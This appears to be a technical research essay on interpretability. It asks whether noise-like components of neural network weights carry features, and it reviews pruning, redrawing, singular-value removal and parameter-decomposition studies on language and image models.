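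How much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose. "Remap the previous character" is enough to describe the algorithm. Reading or changing that feature after the remapping requires knowing the directions, and therefore the particular matrix. Random layers with nonlinearities can also do more than carry features. For example, transformers learned addition with only their embeddings and unembedding trained.

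### Four interventions

Four interventions on a noise-like component Δ can help distinguish a channel from leftover noise:

- Delete Δ.
- Redraw Δ, replacing it with a fresh random matrix of the same size and variance.
- Redraw Δ and refit the reader, which means retraining only the later weights that read its output.
- Remove Δ only on the input directions that active features use.

A redraw changes where each feature goes but, unlike deletion, keeps the activations at roughly the same overall size, so it tests whether the particular random values matter. Refitting after the redraw tests whether another random matrix would work equally well. When Guth and colleagues redrew weights in image classifiers, they did a limited refit by rotating each layer to match the new weights before it.

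A two-layer linear network shows what to expect. It has 16,384 inputs and a hidden layer of width 4,096. There are 10,000 features, each with its own input, and 50 are active at strength 1. The first matrix is S + Δ, where S is the part we understand. S sends feature i to direction sᵢ and Δ sends it to direction dᵢ, and all these directions are independent random unit vectors. The second matrix reads feature i with a probe bᵢ. Consider three cases:

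- Δ is the only carrier: S is zero and bᵢ = dᵢ.
- Δ is unused: both parts carry the features, but bᵢ = sᵢ.
- Both are used: bᵢ = (sᵢ + dᵢ)/2.

The table gives the average reading of an active feature and its typical error. It includes a refit after deletion as an extra check. For the last row, we remove Δ on the inputs of 100 features and read those features.

| Intervention | Δ is the only carrier | Δ is unused | Both are used |
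|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ± 0.11 | 1 ± 0.16 | 1 ± 0.11 |
| Delete Δ | 0 | 1 ± 0.11 | 0.5 ± 0.08 |
| Delete Δ and refit the reader | 0 | 1 ± 0.11 | 1 ± 0.11 |
| Redraw Δ | 0 ± 0.11 | 1 ± 0.16 | 0.5 ± 0.11 |
| Redraw Δ and refit the reader | 1 ± 0.11 | 1 ± 0.11 | 1 ± 0.11 |
| Remove Δ on 100 features' inputs | 0 ± 0.11 | 1 ± 0.16 | 0.5 ± 0.11 |

If Δ is unused, deleting it improves the readings, because its output was only interference. If both parts are used, deleting Δ halves every reading, even though S still carries all the features. A reader with a threshold at 1/2 would then miss about half of the active features. Refitting after deletion restores the readings in this case, but can't when Δ was the only carrier. So damage from deletion alone doesn't show that Δ was the only carrier.

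Recovery after a redraw and refit is also ambiguous. Suppose Δ is a learned memory in which each dᵢ is an output vector that training linked to input i. If these output vectors are spread at random, Δ looks like a random matrix, and the first column of the table still applies. But the redraw destroys the stored links, and the refit has to relearn them from data, so a rare pair that doesn't appear in that data stays lost.

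When Δ is only a random carrier, the second matrix already stores which feature belongs to which output, so we can write down the new reader without any data by replacing each old direction dᵢ with the new one. Researchers can test whether Δ is only a carrier by leaving some known features out of the refit. If they can calculate working readers for those features from the new random matrix and the old reader, Δ was acting as a carrier. Otherwise, Δ may have stored the links between features and outputs itself.

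Removing Δ only on certain directions is the most specific of the four interventions, and a natural control is to remove Δ on 100 of the 6,384 inputs that no feature uses. This control changes no reading in any of the three cases. In a real network, features overlap, so removing one feature's direction also removes part of other features. Researchers can also test only the features they have already identified.

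## What happens when random-looking weights are removed

Most researchers who have removed random-looking weights from a trained network deleted them and measured the average loss or accuracy. They did not redraw the weights at random or refit the later layers, so their results show how much performance drops but rarely why. Some of these experiments also removed weak weights that were learned in training, rather than noise.

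### One tenth of the singular values at a time

Staats and colleagues tested a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia. They sorted the singular values of each matrix from largest to smallest and divided them into tenths. They picked one type of matrix, such as the query matrices, set the same tenth to zero in every layer, and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books.

| Matrix type | Largest tenth | Middle tenths | Smallest tenth |
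|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | Large rise | Smaller rises further down the spectrum | Little effect |
| Attention output | Large rise | Little effect | Little effect |
| MLP (both matrices) | Large rise | Smallest rises | Larger rise than the middle tenths |

The attention-output matrices are the most relevant here because their singular values stay almost entirely within the Marchenko–Pastur range. They were also the least sensitive to removal. In the tenth block, their singular vectors overlapped with the main directions of the activations after 1,000 training steps, but the overlap later disappeared. In the fifteenth block, the strongest directions still overlapped at the end of training. Staats and colleagues conclude that these matrices stayed close to their random start and learned relatively little.

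The removal test can't rule out that the noise-like part carries features. If an attention-output matrix were purely random and every feature passed through it, removing some singular values would lower a matched probe's reading by their share of the sum of squared singular values. In a large square random matrix, the largest tenth holds 31% of that sum and the smallest tenth holds 0.08%. Removing any one tenth would therefore leave a reading of at least 0.69, and a reader with a threshold at 1/2 would still detect most active features, even though removing all the singular values would destroy every reading.

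A random carrier would thus show much the same pattern as a matrix with a few learned directions, with most of the damage coming from removing the largest tenth. To help tell the two apart, researchers could keep the singular values in the noise-like range but replace their singular vectors with random ones. They could also check the size of the bulk. If λ was 0.1, weight decay should have shrunk this model's initial weights to about 11% of their original size, so a much larger bulk must come mostly from training.

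The MLP results are easier to interpret. These matrices are four times as long in one dimension as in the other, so if they were random, the largest tenth of their singular values would hold 19% of the sum of squares and the smallest tenth 3%. Removing smaller singular values from a random carrier would therefore do steadily less damage. Instead, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing the middle tenths, which points to learned structure.

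Staats and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the matrices. The singular values of a non-square matrix all start well above zero, so training can encode information by shrinking one direction relative to the others. In a square matrix, many singular values already start near zero. The result is a good reason not to discard weights just because they are small, but many of the small singular values that mattered are also outliers, so it provides little evidence about weights that look like noise.

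### Before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues also removed singular values from BERT, an older language model, which they fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. This time they removed the same tenth from every matrix except the embeddings. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning kept accuracy within the normal variation between training runs, but removing it afterwards made accuracy fall sharply. Removing the largest tenth was very harmful in both cases.

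They conclude that fine-tuning works largely through the small singular values, and use this to reconcile two earlier results. In 2022, Hsu, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned their models before compressing them, and found the small values essential. In *The Truth Is in There* (2023), Sharma, Ash and Misra removed small singular values from selected layers, a method known as LASER, and some answers improved without further fine-tuning.

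But removing weights before fine-tuning also gives the rest of the network a chance to adapt, so the comparison is close to one between deletion with a refit and deletion without one. In the earlier two-layer example, deleting one of two parts that both carried the features halved every reading, and a refit restored the readings. The directions with small singular values in BERT may likewise have carried information before fine-tuning that other weights could learn to replace. Researchers could test this by undoing only the changes that fine-tuning made along those directions.

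The LASER result fits the case in which the deleted weights added only interference and deleting them made the readings more accurate. It is evidence against the idea that networks need all their weak components. But better benchmark answers don't show that the components were useless for everything else. To find out, researchers would have to remove the components' response to particular known features and test the model on text where those features are active.

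### Cutting at the edge of the random range

In image classifiers, removing the noise-like bulk of the weight matrices' singular values often reduces accuracy only slightly. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* cites a 2023 study by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow that found this, and compares two ways of choosing the cutoff. Both fit a Marchenko–Pastur curve to the singular values and discard those below its upper edge, with a small margin for chance fluctuations.

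The two methods kept 138 and 117 of the 500 singular values in the fully connected layer of LeNet, a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. After singular values were removed from all layers, accuracy was 76.3% with either method. In one layer of a larger network, AlexNet, only 10 of 4,096 singular values lay above the edge.

The paper also estimates how closely the surviving singular vectors match those of an underlying "signal" matrix. As the researchers kept more singular values, this score and the test accuracy rose together, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.93. But the calculation assumes that only the signal helps prediction, so if the noise carried features, the score would not reflect their loss. The cut also deletes any learned connection too weak to produce an outlier, such as the one of strength 0.9 in the earlier example.

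These classifiers seem to do well without most of their noise-like weights. They were trained with SGD for only 30 passes through the data, so much of what was removed probably came from initialization. However, sorting pictures into ten classes may take only a few dozen directions per layer, as Guth and colleagues found. A language model has to distinguish far more features, so the result may not apply to language models.

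### When features have no other route

Staats and colleagues found the opposite in networks that had to rely on random weights. They trained two classifiers with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10. One learned normally and reached 53% accuracy. The other, a lazy network whose weights barely moved during training, reached 44%. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values hardly affected the normal network but clearly harmed the lazy one. The lazy network remained more vulnerable until they had removed about 90%, at which point both networks were guessing.

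In a second experiment, they froze the first two layers of a network at their random initial values and trained the rest. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained version. They then removed singular values from those two layers in both networks until 80% of their sum was gone. The accuracy of the network with frozen layers fell to chance, while the fully trained one still scored 50%.

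Removing the smallest values first would leave a square random matrix with about a tenth of its directions, and a matched probe's reading would fall from 1 to about 0.3. The trained layers could tolerate such a cut because training had concentrated what the later layers needed into a few strong directions. The frozen layers could not concentrate it this way, so the later layers had to use whatever the random weights passed on.

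This is direct evidence that later layers can depend on weights a spectral method would discard. As in the other frozen-layer experiments, though, the features had to pass through the random matrices. The experiment also didn't redraw the matrices and refit, so it doesn't show whether other random matrices would have worked equally well.

### Little energy, large effect

Researchers using spectral methods often judge an approximation by its energy, the share of the sum of squared singular values that it keeps. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) shows that this measure can be misleading. Xu trained 15 small transformers, with 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters, to compute x + y, xy and x² + y² modulo 97. The models first memorized their training examples and began to solve new ones much later, a pattern known as grokking. All 15 ended with average test accuracy above 97%.

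For each matrix in the shared layers, Xu calculated the change during training:

ΔW = W_final − W_initial

Xu then replaced ΔW with its best approximation of a given rank (the number of singular values kept) and added the result back to the initial weights. The embeddings and output layers kept their trained values. At rank 50, the approximations held about 88% of ΔW's energy, but accuracy was close to the 1% expected from guessing.

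At rank 64, accuracy depended heavily on weight decay. It ranged from 67% to 87% across the three model sizes with the weakest decay (λ = 0.1), and from 3% to 8% with the strongest (λ = 1). All the networks had similar energy distributions, so a plot of their singular values could not have shown which ones would remain accurate at rank 64.

The changes also looked remarkably like noise. Depending on the model, 90% of the energy took 44% to 52% of the singular values, and 99% took 77% to 80%. A large square random matrix needs 51% and 77%. (Some matrices in these networks are twice as long as they are wide, and random ones of that shape need 66% and 93%.)

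Xu concludes that the learned algorithm depends on many weak components, coordinated across all the matrices. If so, discarding learned content because it has little energy can damage the algorithm. The experiment doesn't test the removal of initial noise, because every reconstruction kept the initial weights in full.

Weight decay suggests another explanation. One network took about 157,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 with λ = 0.1. By the formula in the previous section, less than a millionth of each initial weight should remain in the final weight. ΔW must therefore contain the initial matrix with its sign reversed, which cancels the copy Xu added back. A truncated ΔW cancels only part of that copy, and the leftover noise could ruin the network even if the learned part was simple.

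This would explain why the changes looked so noise-like and why stronger decay made truncation more harmful, since decay makes the final weights smaller compared with the initial noise. It also fits Xu's finding that only five directions, each describing a coordinated movement of all the weights during training, were enough to recover at least 93% of each network's accuracy. Weight decay moves the initial weights towards zero along a single such direction. Truncating the final weights instead of the changes would help decide between the two explanations.

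### Parameter decomposition and its remainder

The decomposition method used by Bushnaq and colleagues, called adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, does not discard weights by their size or singular values. It writes each matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

where each piece reads one direction v and writes one direction u. Unlike singular vectors, these directions can overlap, and there can be more pieces than dimensions.

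A separate network estimates which pieces the model needs on each token. Training rewards it for selecting as few as possible, while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when the other pieces are weakened or removed. Some removals are random, and an optimizer chooses others to do as much damage as possible. The remainder Δ always counts as unneeded.

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to split 24 matrices in a language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces. Only about 10,000 of these pieces were needed to any noticeable extent, and about 205 were needed on an average token. The table shows the model's loss with different parts left out.

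| Weights kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces rated above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last column gives the point in the original training run at which the model had the same loss. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a rise of only 0.01 is equivalent to losing nearly a fifth of the training compute.

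The small size of Δ is another reason to doubt that it is an important random channel. Its entries have a root-mean-square size of about 0.0015, so if Δ were a random 768 × 768 matrix, it would shrink vectors to about 4% of their length. Most components that read the output could not distinguish so faint a signal from interference. But a matrix with the same root-mean-square size could also contain one learned connection of strength 1.2. If the model rarely used that connection, removing it would hardly change the average loss.

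Nobody seems to have published a test of whether Δ is noise-like or carries features. Researchers could compare its singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur law, then remove its response to known features one at a time. Redrawing Δ at random would show whether its particular values matter.

Much of the model's noise may be in the pieces rather than in Δ. Training heavily penalized the size of Δ, so the roughly 29,000 pieces that the model almost never needs may have absorbed random-looking weights. Removing only Δ leaves those pieces in place. If the optimizer applied weight decay in the same way as AdamW, about 19% of each initial weight survived in this model, and that random part must be in the pieces or in Δ. The last row of the table shows the loss when the unneeded pieces are removed as well, but that loss is higher partly because of mistakes about which pieces are needed.

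Results from an earlier version of the method suggest that parameter decomposition can recognize a channel. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) took a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions and inserted an identity matrix, which only passed the features along. The method recovered the matrix as two pieces that were needed on almost every input, and found five more pieces for the features. This version had no separate remainder, because training pushed the pieces to add up to the original weights.

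A random matrix that the network relied on should also appear as pieces that are needed nearly all the time. But in a large model, the penalty on needed pieces discourages this result. Passing on every direction in a 768-dimensional space would take 768 pieces on each token, far more than the 205 that VPD used on average in the whole model. The low count could mean that the model has no such channel, or that the penalty led VPD to accept some error instead of representing one.

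VPD has also not yet worked well on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model was shown four text examples that activated one piece of the matrix and one example that activated another, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. VPD's pieces scored 0.37, 0.20 and 0.22 on the three models, while those from a new method, ASPD, scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57.

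ASPD ties each piece to a feature in the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output on ordinary text. It doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights, so it doesn't record what it leaves out. When Cao and colleagues added this requirement to a related method, its score on the Qwen matrix fell from 0.60 to 0.36. Some weights are evidently hard to interpret with these methods, but the experiment doesn't show whether those weights do anything useful. Weights that matter only on rare text could be left out of the explanation without anyone noticing.

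The Qwen matrix is an attention-output matrix. ASPD also found pieces in GPT-2's attention-output matrices that respond to repeated names and repeated patterns of tokens. So attention-output matrices can contain specific learned connections, although Cao and colleagues did not test whether these particular matrices look random.

### The opposite mistake

Keeping every weight in an explanation can be misleading too, because it can turn side effects of superposition into apparent mechanisms. Olah and colleagues study this with a network that compresses features using a matrix W and reads them back with its transpose. The connection from feature j to feature i is then an entry of

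U = WᵀW

The network only has to reproduce each feature, so the useful connections run from each feature to itself. All the others are interference weights. Olah and colleagues also consider a practical definition, under which a connection counts as interference if deleting it alone doesn't raise the loss.

Two such networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, were trained from different random starts. The useful connections were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful connections and interference weights were similar in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

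A million features have a trillion possible connections, only a million of which link a feature to itself. If the features have random directions in a layer of width 4,096, more than half a million interference weights would by chance be larger than 0.078 in size, five times the typical value. Genuine connections between different features would be hard to pick out if they were weaker than this.

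Deleting a random-looking matrix would not solve this problem, because it would remove both the accidental connections and any useful ones that pass through it.

Comparing networks trained from different random starts can help if researchers compare the complete connection from the original feature to the neuron that uses it, rather than the raw weights. Two networks may send the same feature through different random matrices and still use it in the same way. Their raw weights would have almost nothing in common, but their complete connections would be similar. Discarding every raw weight that differs between the networks would therefore discard the channel.

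Deleting interference weights one at a time also can't show that it is safe to delete many of them together, because their errors partly cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar problem with circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little noise. If 1,000 such circuits each add an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.0035, the total error is typically about 0.11. Removing only the circuits whose errors are negative on that input would leave a total error of about 1.4, more than the strength of an active feature.
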